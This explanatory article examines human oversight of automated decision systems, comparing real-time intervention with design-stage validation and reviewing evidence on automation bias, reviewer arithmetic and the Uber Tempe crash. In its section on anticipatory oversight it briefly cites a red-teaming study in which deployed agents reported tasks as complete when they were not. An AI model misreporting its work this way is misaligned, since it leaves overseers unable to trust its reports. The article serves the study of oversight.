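# Human Oversight of Automated Decision Systems: Intervening in Operation or Validating by Design

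## What is the difference between intervening in operation and validating by design?

An automated decision system is software, with or without artificial intelligence (AI), that makes or recommends decisions with real consequences. Such systems assess benefit claims, score loan applicants, read medical scans and apply a car's brakes. Some are now software agents, AI programs that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, such as clearing an inbox. People can oversee these systems in two broad ways. In operational intervention, a person approves, changes, overrides or stops the system's decisions while it is in use. In design-stage validation, people test the system and build limits and checks into it before anyone uses or changes it.

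An automated decision system does not have to use AI. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, software is in scope if it assists or replaces human judgment, whether it uses a neural network or a short list of hand-written rules. This includes software that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction and software that recommends approving or denying a benefit, even where an officer makes the final decision. Software that only applies an age limit of 18 is out of scope if the regulation states the limit clearly, because applying the rule requires no judgment. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, also includes systems without AI. The EDPS is more cautious about software that only recommends, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) puts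 such software in a separate class of "decision-support systems". But where operators rely heavily on the recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it decided alone.

The provider is the organisation that develops a system, such as a company that sells fraud-scoring software. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a welfare agency that runs the software on its claimants. The operators are the people who work with the system day to day, such as the agency's caseworkers. An agency that writes its own software is both provider and deployer.

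Verification checks that a system or an output meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that the system is fit for its real use, which includes asking whether the requirements were the right ones. At NASA, the US space agency, engineers run verification tests in a controlled environment against an approved set of requirements, and validation tests under realistic or simulated conditions, with typical users in mind. Suppose a fraud detector is required to flag every claimant whose declared income differs from the tax record by more than a tenth. Software that does this passes verification, but it fails validation if most such gaps come from late payslips. NASA advises engineers to keep asking whether they are building the right product, starting in the earliest phases, when changing direction is still easy. "Design-stage validation", the name for one of the two forms of oversight,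 covers both kinds of test, along with the limits, checks and delays that people build into the system.

### A gate and a switch

The usual vocabulary for human involvement is confused. Computer scientists use "human in the loop" both for a worker who labels training data and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose replacing the spatial metaphor with a causal question: would a decision still be made if the person did nothing?

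Baum and Laux call a person "in the loop" if no run of the process can produce a decision without that person's contribution. They compare this person to a gate. An example is a judge who has a reoffending score in front of her and must still pass sentence. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them, as when a safety operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. They compare this person to a switch, which somebody can pull but which need not move for the process to run.

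Intervening in operation and validating by design can look the same when the human acts. When the warehouse operator halts a robot, that outcome depends on him, just as no sentence would be passed without the judge. They differ in all the other cases, where the operator does nothing and the robots carry on.

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop oversight into three modes by timing. In the synchronous mode, a person watches in real time and can step in at once. In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews logs or audits at intervals and changes the system's future behavior. The three-month study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) classes its own setting as asynchronous because people reviewed the system periodically. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets and revises the limits within which the system may act, instead of judging each decision. A person who watches or audits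 judges whether a decision was acceptable, whereas a person who sets limits judges whether the range of decisions open to the system is narrow enough. Software practitioners who work with AI assistants already do something like all three. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they set constraints in advance, follow the work as it happens or review the result, depending on risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure.

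One objection to anticipatory oversight is that it would seem to make every engineer an overseer, since every design choice constrains what a system does later. Baum and Laux answer that setting limits in advance counts as oversight only if three conditions hold. First, the system is already deployed, so the person is acting on a live process. Second, the limits concern a specific deployment, such as one agency's claimants, rather than the product in general. Third, the person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits accordingly. They give the third condition the most weight, because a choice that nobody can revisit in the light of experience is only a design choice.

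The test makes sense only if we distinguish the provider's timescale from the deployer's. For the provider, a system is in operation from its first deployment until someone retires it. During that period, each deployer repeatedly configures the system, uses it and inspects the results. An agency that adjusts a threshold on Monday morning, before the week's claims go through, is acting before operation on its own timescale but during operation on the provider's.

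### Four points of comparison

| | Operational intervention | Design-stage validation |
|---|---|---|
| When people act | While the system is in use | Before release, and again before each change |
| What they act on | Usually one decision; in an audit, a batch of them | The process, and so every decision after it |
| Who acts | Operators, supervisors and auditors, mostly at the deployer | Engineers and testers at the provider; whoever sets the limits at the deployer |
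| What happens if nobody acts | In the loop: no decision issues. On the loop: the decision stands | An untested system goes live with its faults; limits already built in go on working |

The last row matters most in practice. If an approver in the loop falls ill, the system stops and everyone notices, but if a supervisor on the loop falls ill, decisions go out as before and perhaps nobody notices. A built-in limit has the great advantage of needing no one on duty, but it also continues to apply long after the circumstances that justified it have changed.

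Anticipatory oversight belongs partly to both approaches. Setting a limit is design-stage work, since it happens before the decisions it governs and applies to all of them. Revising the limit because of what the system did last month ties that work to a system in use. Classifying the practice matters less than making someone responsible for both setting the limit and reviewing how the system behaved under it.

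The row on who acts is also a simplification, because one person can hold several roles. Baum and Laux say that human oversight proper is always an on-the-loop role, because someone who must act for the process to work is part of it and is badly placed to stand back from it. Others use the word "oversight" more loosely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, lists in-the-loop approval as one of several forms of oversight. Both sides can accept the practical worry that one person's roles may conflict, as when a recruiter must both pick the best candidates and guard against unfair rankings. Where no second person is available at the front line, Baum and Laux recommend putting an independent person further back.

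*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an arrangement for a hospital. A radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient. A system designer watches for drift, the slow decay of a model's accuracy, across many patients and eventually retrains the model. A compliance officer, working from patient reports, can also order retraining. The radiologist's correction is operational intervention. Retraining changes the system, so the system should go through design-stage validation again before anyone relies on it.

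### One wrong fraud flag

An invented case shows how the forms of oversight work together. A welfare agency runs software that gives every claimant a fraud score from 0 to 100 and suspends payment to anyone who scores 80 or more. In March an employer pays one claimant two months' wages at once. She has done nothing wrong, but her tax record no longer matches the income she declared, and the software gives her a score of 83.

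Months earlier, before release, the provider had done design-stage validation by running the software on old cases with known outcomes. Verification alone could not have helped the claimant, because the software was required to flag mismatched incomes and did so. Validation might have helped if the testers had included enough people with irregular pay, but only by improving the odds for claimants like her. Nobody could have examined her own flag at that stage, because it did not exist yet.

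The threshold of 80 is a limit the agency chose before launch, so it too belongs to design-stage validation. With a threshold of 85, the claimant would have kept her money, but so would any real fraudster who scored between 80 and 84. If the agency checks every month how many flags proved wrong and adjusts the threshold in response, it goes beyond design and exercises anticipatory oversight, because it meets all three parts of Baum and Laux's test.

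The agency waits ten days between the flag and the suspension, and sends the claimant a letter during that time. This wait is an example of deliberate friction, which is a delay, extra step or second opinion added so that a decision gets more thought or checking. It is a design-stage measure because the agency decided on it once, in advance, for everybody. The delay doesn't correct a wrong decision by itself, because if nobody reads the claimant's reply, she still loses her payment ten days later.

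The caseworker can read it, and cancelling the flag is operational intervention. The agency could have arranged the caseworker's part in two ways. If a suspension requires a signature, the caseworker is in the loop, and payments continue during a backlog. If the suspension takes effect on day eleven unless somebody cancels it, the caseworker is on the loop, and the same backlog causes payments to stop. Even if the screen, staff and workload are identical, the default determines whether the claimant can pay her rent. The EDPS uses a similar case, in which income records conflict with declared income, as an example of when a system should alert a person and, if necessary, hand over the decision. Somebody has to build that hand-over, since a system will not necessarily stop when it is uncertain.

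In June an auditor reviews the spring's flags and finds that back pay caused many of the wrong ones. Her review is asynchronous on-the-loop oversight. Having the claimant's money restored would be operational intervention, though three months late. If she asks the provider to spread wages over the months when people earned them, she is changing the process, and the new rule needs testing before release, as the old one did.

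### Two hard cases

One car can involve several kinds of human oversight, because each label describes a person's relation to one process rather than to the car as a whole. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks the driver to confirm lane changes, which puts the driver in the loop for those, and chooses its own route unless the driver overrules it, which puts the driver on the loop for routing. If someone can adjust the sensitivity or trigger distance of the car's automatic emergency braking, perhaps within a range set by law, Baum and Laux class this as anticipatory oversight. The braking still resembles design-stage validation, because the car brakes too fast for anyone to intervene in the emergency itself.

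How well the label fits depends on how people use the setting. A delivery firm easily passes the test if it reads its vans' braking records each month, finds needless stops in narrow streets and adjusts the trigger distance. A driver who picks "medium" on the day of purchase and never opens the menu again is harder to classify. The driver can still change the setting, as the wording of the test requires, but lacks the continuing relationship with a running system on which Baum and Laux base the whole distinction. It seems more accurate to call that driver a customer who made a choice. In either case, the provider must first validate every setting it offers.

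The other hard case is an approval step that people design in advance and a person carries out in operation. Software agents increasingly come with such steps. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a specification that requires human review for predefined actions. When an agent reaches one of these actions, the surrounding software enforces the checkpoint. The agent may also request help when it is uncertain, and the component that coordinates the agents may trigger manual review when costs rise or behaviour looks unusual.

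An approval step involves both design and operation. Deciding which actions need approval, and what the approver will see, is design-stage work. Giving or refusing approval is operational intervention, with the approver in the loop for that action and, at most, on the loop for everything else the agent does. Separating the two is useful because either can fail without the other. The designers may leave a dangerous action off the list of those needing approval, so even a careful approver is never asked about it. Or the list may be right, but the approver accepts every request without scrutiny; *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

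Designers can also put the checkpoint in the wrong place. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the exchange is "notification rather than control", because the user can respond but can no longer intervene.

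### When a person's oversight is effective

Holding the right position is therefore not enough for effective oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and derive four conditions that the overseer must meet.

They call the first "causal power", meaning that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power the person needs depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees an admissions tool may only need to be able to disregard its ranking and report the fault. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. In the welfare agency, a cancel button would be a pseudo-option if the software restored the flag overnight.

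Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. A caseworker who sees the number 83 but no payslips does not know enough. The person also needs enough time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The person's judgment may also have lost its independence. Baum and Laux imagine an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that its models have shaped how she recognizes danger, which affects her judgment even when she overrides the system.

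Self-control means that the person can choose any available course of action and follow it through. Sleep deprivation and boredom both remove it. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, Sterz and colleagues count the oversight as ineffective, and the job is at fault. A reflex can still count as self-controlled, as when a worker hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot strikes a colleague.

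Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risk. Someone with racist views who oversees university admissions might meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm. A milder example is the caseworker whose manager counts suspensions as savings.

Sterz and colleagues argue that power, access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. By this reasoning, a caseworker who had no means of spotting the back pay was not morally responsible for missing it. The account is conceptual, and they leave words like "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose because the requirements vary by job. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. Gaube and colleagues tie effectiveness to whether harms become rarer and less severe, which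 an organisation could in principle measure.

Operational intervention depends heavily on decisions made by people other than the operator. Sterz and colleagues discuss the factors that help or hinder an overseer: the options for intervening, the explanations on the screen, the preselection of cases, training, workload, and automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. Providers and deployers control most of these factors, largely before the operator starts work.

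### Real-time or anticipatory oversight

The EDPS holds that real-time oversight can be the most consequential kind, because an operator can still review a system's decision and prevent harm before the decision takes effect. A pre-release test comes too early to do this, and an audit comes too late. The EDPS does not think a person's presence is enough, and spends much of its paper on cases in which it was not, but it sees the time between a decision and its effect as the best chance to protect a given individual.

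Baum and Laux reach a different view for software agents. They argue that an agent may act so fast, so opaquely and on such a scale that neither watching it nor reviewing its actions afterwards is enough, but that anticipatory oversight remains viable. Gaube and colleagues also think that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and that these systems may need guardrails before deployment.

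An operator with ample time to examine each decision can still miss an unacceptable pattern across them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of delegating the work. Even if she did so, she would find a good reason for each meeting the agent declined, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Over a week, however, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would never accept that pattern, but she could not detect it by reviewing each refusal on its own.

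The window for intervention that the EDPS relies on protects people when the harm is visible in a single decision and that decision can be delayed. A benefit suspension meets both requirements, and the agency can extend the window by as many days as it likes. Emergency braking cannot be delayed. Delaying the agent's refusals would not help, because the harm is not visible in any single refusal.

For cases like the last, Baum and colleagues propose that the group leader write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it in doubtful cases, and when it must hand control back. She then lets it run, inspects the pattern of its actions and revises the document. Because the hand-back conditions bring back real-time intervention at moments she has chosen, Baum and colleagues present the anticipatory and reactive modes as complements. This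 is more moderate than the earlier suggestion that anticipatory oversight may be all that is left. The *Singapore Consensus* similarly proposes that, since people cannot approve every action in a long chain, they should decide at defined points, which deployers set according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action.

Baum and colleagues name several weaknesses of the anticipatory mode. It requires regular attention from a busy person. It also produces documents, inspection records and revision histories, which can give an appearance of control even when no one is exercising it. And an agent may not keep to the limits. They cite a live red-teaming study, in which researchers attack a system to find its faults, that catalogued eleven ways in which deployed agents failed. Some agents reported a task as complete when the state of the underlying system showed it was not, which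 is a problem for oversight that depends on inspecting what the agent did. Baum and colleagues accept that if a high-risk agent needs anticipatory oversight and current technology cannot support it, the deployer should put off using the agent until it can.

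## How well do people catch a system's errors while it runs?

People who oversee a running system do one of two jobs. Some judge its outputs one at a time, such as a caseworker who signs off fraud flags or a radiologist who corrects AI-generated reports. Others watch a system that nearly always works and must step in when it fails, such as a safety operator in a self-driving test car. Both jobs are harder than they look, for largely different reasons.

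A reviewer's main difficulty is that she sees the system's conclusion before forming her own, as when a caseworker opens a file marked 83. This invites automation bias, which can lead her to accept a wrong flag or skim past a file without one. The EDPS points out that the software has also already selected which data count and drawn inferences from them. She reviews the result but cannot see those earlier steps.

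An operator may also lack the authority to disagree with the system, or feel that she lacks it. According to the EDPS, operators hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. Sometimes reviewers have no power at all. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power over how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

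In 2017 the police force in Durham, England, adopted a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the rating, which the EDPS treats as a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of that bias by itself, because officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. Cases in which researchers know the system was wrong provide better evidence.

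Monitoring an automated system is hard because almost nothing happens most of the time. Engineers and psychologists knew this long before modern AI. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the record of a 2025 research seminar, includes a talk in which Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued that many of the "new" problems of overseeing AI are "not so new at all". The best-known early statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She observed that designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate, which is usually monitoring the process and taking over when it goes wrong. Citing earlier vigilance studies, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an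 hour on a display where very little happens.

Taking over from an automated system is also difficult. An operator who has only been watching a process must work out its state during an emergency, whereas one who controls it by hand already knows roughly what that state is. Manual skill fades without practice, but taking over requires more skill than usual. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The EDPS attributes the pilots' struggle to override the software partly to inadequate training and limited transparency.

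### The arithmetic of review

It seems obvious that a second look can only help, but this is false even for a simple yes-or-no decision. Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones, and mistakenly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. Review then removes *e* × *d* errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *f* new ones. It reduces the total only if

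*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

and the error rate afterwards is *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, it produces 200 errors and 9,800 right answers. A careful reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors fixes 120 of them, but if she also overturns 2% of the right answers, she adds 196 new errors. The total rises to 276, so her review increases the error rate from 2% to 2.76%.

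This reviewer catches more than half of all errors and leaves 98% of right answers alone, but she still introduces more errors than she corrects, because the system produces 49 right answers for every wrong one. To reduce errors, she would have to be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, and she is only 30 times as likely. If the system erred in 20% of cases, she would need a ratio of just over 4, and she would cut the error rate to 9.6%. An improvement in the provider's software can therefore turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one, even if her own work stays the same.

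The inequality gives all errors equal weight, though they often differ in how much harm they do. In the example, review is still worthwhile if leaving a wrong decision in place does more than about 1.6 times the harm of overturning a right one. That may well be true of a wrongly suspended benefit. The value of *e* also depends on which decisions the reviewer sees. If she checks only fraud flags, *e* is the share of flags that are wrong, which can be far higher than the system's overall error rate.

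Telling the reviewer to be more suspicious may not help, because she will then overturn more right decisions as well as more wrong ones. Psychologists analyse this with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a person can tell two things apart and how readily they raise an alarm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to AI oversight. To raise *d* without raising *f*, the reviewer needs something that helps her tell wrong decisions from right ones, such as more time or a document the software never had.

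Few deployers know any of the three numbers, and front-line experience is a poor way to estimate them. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, notes that clinicians see such alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a model's performance across a population.

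### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known measurement of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw a suggested rating for each one. They believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

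| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Resulting error rate (suggestions alone: 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 29% |

The last column applies the arithmetic of review to Dratsch and colleagues' figures, in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than someone who accepted every suggestion without checking it, and only slightly. Experience helped most when the suggestion was wrong and made little difference when it was right. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was.

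These figures are not a reliable guide to performance in a real clinic. Sánchez points out that no patient's care depended on the ratings, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 difficult images without one. It establishes that wrong suggestions can mislead expert readers, but it doesn't measure how much harm this does in routine screening.

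A July 2026 study did include unaided reading, and looked at cancers that the AI had failed to flag. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while an eye tracker followed their gaze. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers they found, was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Readers looked less closely at these images, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But its result is more worrying than the 2023 one, because readers using AI missed cancers that they could find on their own.

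Training people about AI is the usual remedy for missed errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a summer 2025 test of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from the chatbot ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, and named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. These scores average all six cases, including the three with no planted errors.

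The physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not show whether the training helped, but the training did not fully protect the physicians from errors in the advice.

The same team has since tried giving physicians a hint about which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from a newer model, and the advice again contained errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that combined the ratings of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of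 1.4 to 13.9. The result fits the arithmetic, because physicians could use the traffic light to decide which advice to check more closely, rather than being more suspicious of all of it.

In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Part of automation bias may therefore be the way people take any advice when they are unsure. If so, replacing the software with a senior colleague would not remove the problem.

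### Recruiters and lenders with a biased system

Oversight rules often rely on people to catch discrimination as well as inaccuracy. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals were paid according to how well a chosen applicant had done.

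About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the two groups with a model which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

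Despite the warning, participants followed the generic model as often as others followed the fair one, though neither group followed its model very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. This weak influence still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, while those with the fair model favoured neither gender and those with the generic model tended to favour men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality, because the professionals had their own preferences.

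Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a system's advice, rather than automation bias. This is a useful corrective to the medical trials, but the distinction made little difference to the applicants. Participants discounted the advice but were still influenced by it. When they overrode it, they did so partly to suit their own preferences, including when the model was fair.

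The result is harder to interpret because most participants would have earned more by following either model exactly than they earned by their own choices. Those who went along with the discriminatory grades may have wanted the money rather than been deceived. Real recruiters face a similar incentive. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, which is a failure of what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been good.

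Corrected and spoiled decisions are harder to count in hiring, because someone must know which decisions were right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's main law on AI, asks whether a deployer's overseer must follow the provider's interpretation of fairness. If the overseer may use a different one, the same override can be a correction under one interpretation and an error under the other. The analysis concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove that automation bias occurred.

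### When a person and an AI system do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations, with 0.2 considered a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

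The average combines gains and losses. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision.

In one set of experiments, people working alone were right 55% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the AI was right 73% of the time. Together they reached 69%, four points below the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the software, while people who are poor at it cannot tell which of the AI's answers to reject. The experiments did not test this directly.

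A small medical trial described by Sánchez fits the pattern. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, with or without the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled are several years old, and AI systems have improved greatly since, so there are now more tasks where giving a person the final say lowers accuracy.

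A higher score for the AI does not by itself justify removing the person, because, as Vaccaro and colleagues accept, legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. In that case the fair comparison is with a person working alone, and people clearly did better with the AI than without it.

The pessimistic average may partly reflect how researchers design their experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers behind the analysis. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition. When participants saw explanations of the AI's answers but got no feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by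 0.31. When they got both, it tended to do better, by 0.30, though with wide uncertainty.

None of the experiments in the set deliberately varied feedback, so Berger and colleagues treat their result as a correlation and call for trials that do vary it. The idea is still plausible, and it matches what the recruiters and bankers said in their interviews. But feedback is hard for a deployer to provide. A radiologist may wait years to learn whether a dismissed shadow was cancer, and a recruiter never learns how a rejected applicant would have worked out.

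### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo that belonged to the ride-hailing company Uber. A 44-year-old operator sat behind the wheel, with nothing to do but watch and take over if the software failed. The official investigation, published as the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is among the most detailed accounts of a person who failed at this job. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

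The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It relabelled her several times as a vehicle, bicycle or "other", but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, as Smart Cities Dive reported from the findings. An interior camera showed the operator looking down towards the centre console, where, according to the NTSB passages in Bus & Motorcoach News, she had put her phone. The road was dry and street lights were on. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow the car.

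Investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her and not the company. Looking at a phone on duty is plainly wrong, but the NTSB also listed contributing causes at Uber, including poor supervision of operators and no adequate way of dealing with complacency. The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes when the crash happened, well within Bainbridge's half hour, so attention fatigue alone does not explain her lapse. A person who has watched a car drive itself correctly many times has little reason to expect an error at any given moment.

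Uber had removed much of what might have caught her lapse. Less than five months earlier, as Fortune (2019) reported, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. When the computer was driving, the Volvo's own emergency braking and its function for detecting an inattentive driver were switched off. Safety therefore depended on one person's attention, which nobody was checking in real time. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

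After the crash, Uber changed the software and told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. If Uber's own estimate is right, the change would have made the operator's attention unnecessary in this case, and it would have applied to every car at once.

### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge's warning about fading skill now has some support from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it afterwards. According to Sánchez, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards,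 a relative fall of about a fifth.

The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts. Sánchez calls the result an early signal and found no other direct evidence of skill loss that met the review's criteria.

Patients may still benefit overall while the AI is running. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, Repici and colleagues found that AI support raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But the loss of unaided skill still matters for oversight, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone is less able to notice the ones the AI has missed. This would lower *d*, the share of errors caught, without anyone noticing. Sánchez proposes that hospitals periodically audit clinicians' unaided performance, but nobody has yet shown that such audits work as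 a safeguard.

### Cases where people did correct the system

The evidence that people fail to catch a system's errors comes mostly from small experiments with an unusual number of planted errors. Large trials in real clinics have had better results. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and that their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). They would have been more common if radiologists were trusting the AI when it wrongly cleared a scan. Radiologists in Sweden are presumably as prone to automation bias as those elsewhere, but with a good system and ordinary error rates, the bias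 did not cancel the benefit. However, the trial measured the overall results of screening with AI, not how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations that compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence that they caught its errors, since physicians who ignored it would have produced the same result.

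The most direct field evidence of people catching errors comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of suspected child abuse to investigate, and software shows them a risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to calculate some scores from wrong inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. The workers had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

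In that study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from what the software would have produced with correct inputs, so a "wrong" score was not necessarily wrong about the child. The workers also missed some of the faulty scores. But they had heard the caller's account, which the software did not use, and they could look up the family's records. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment had no comparable second source for checking a suggested rating.

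## What can be established before a system is put to use?

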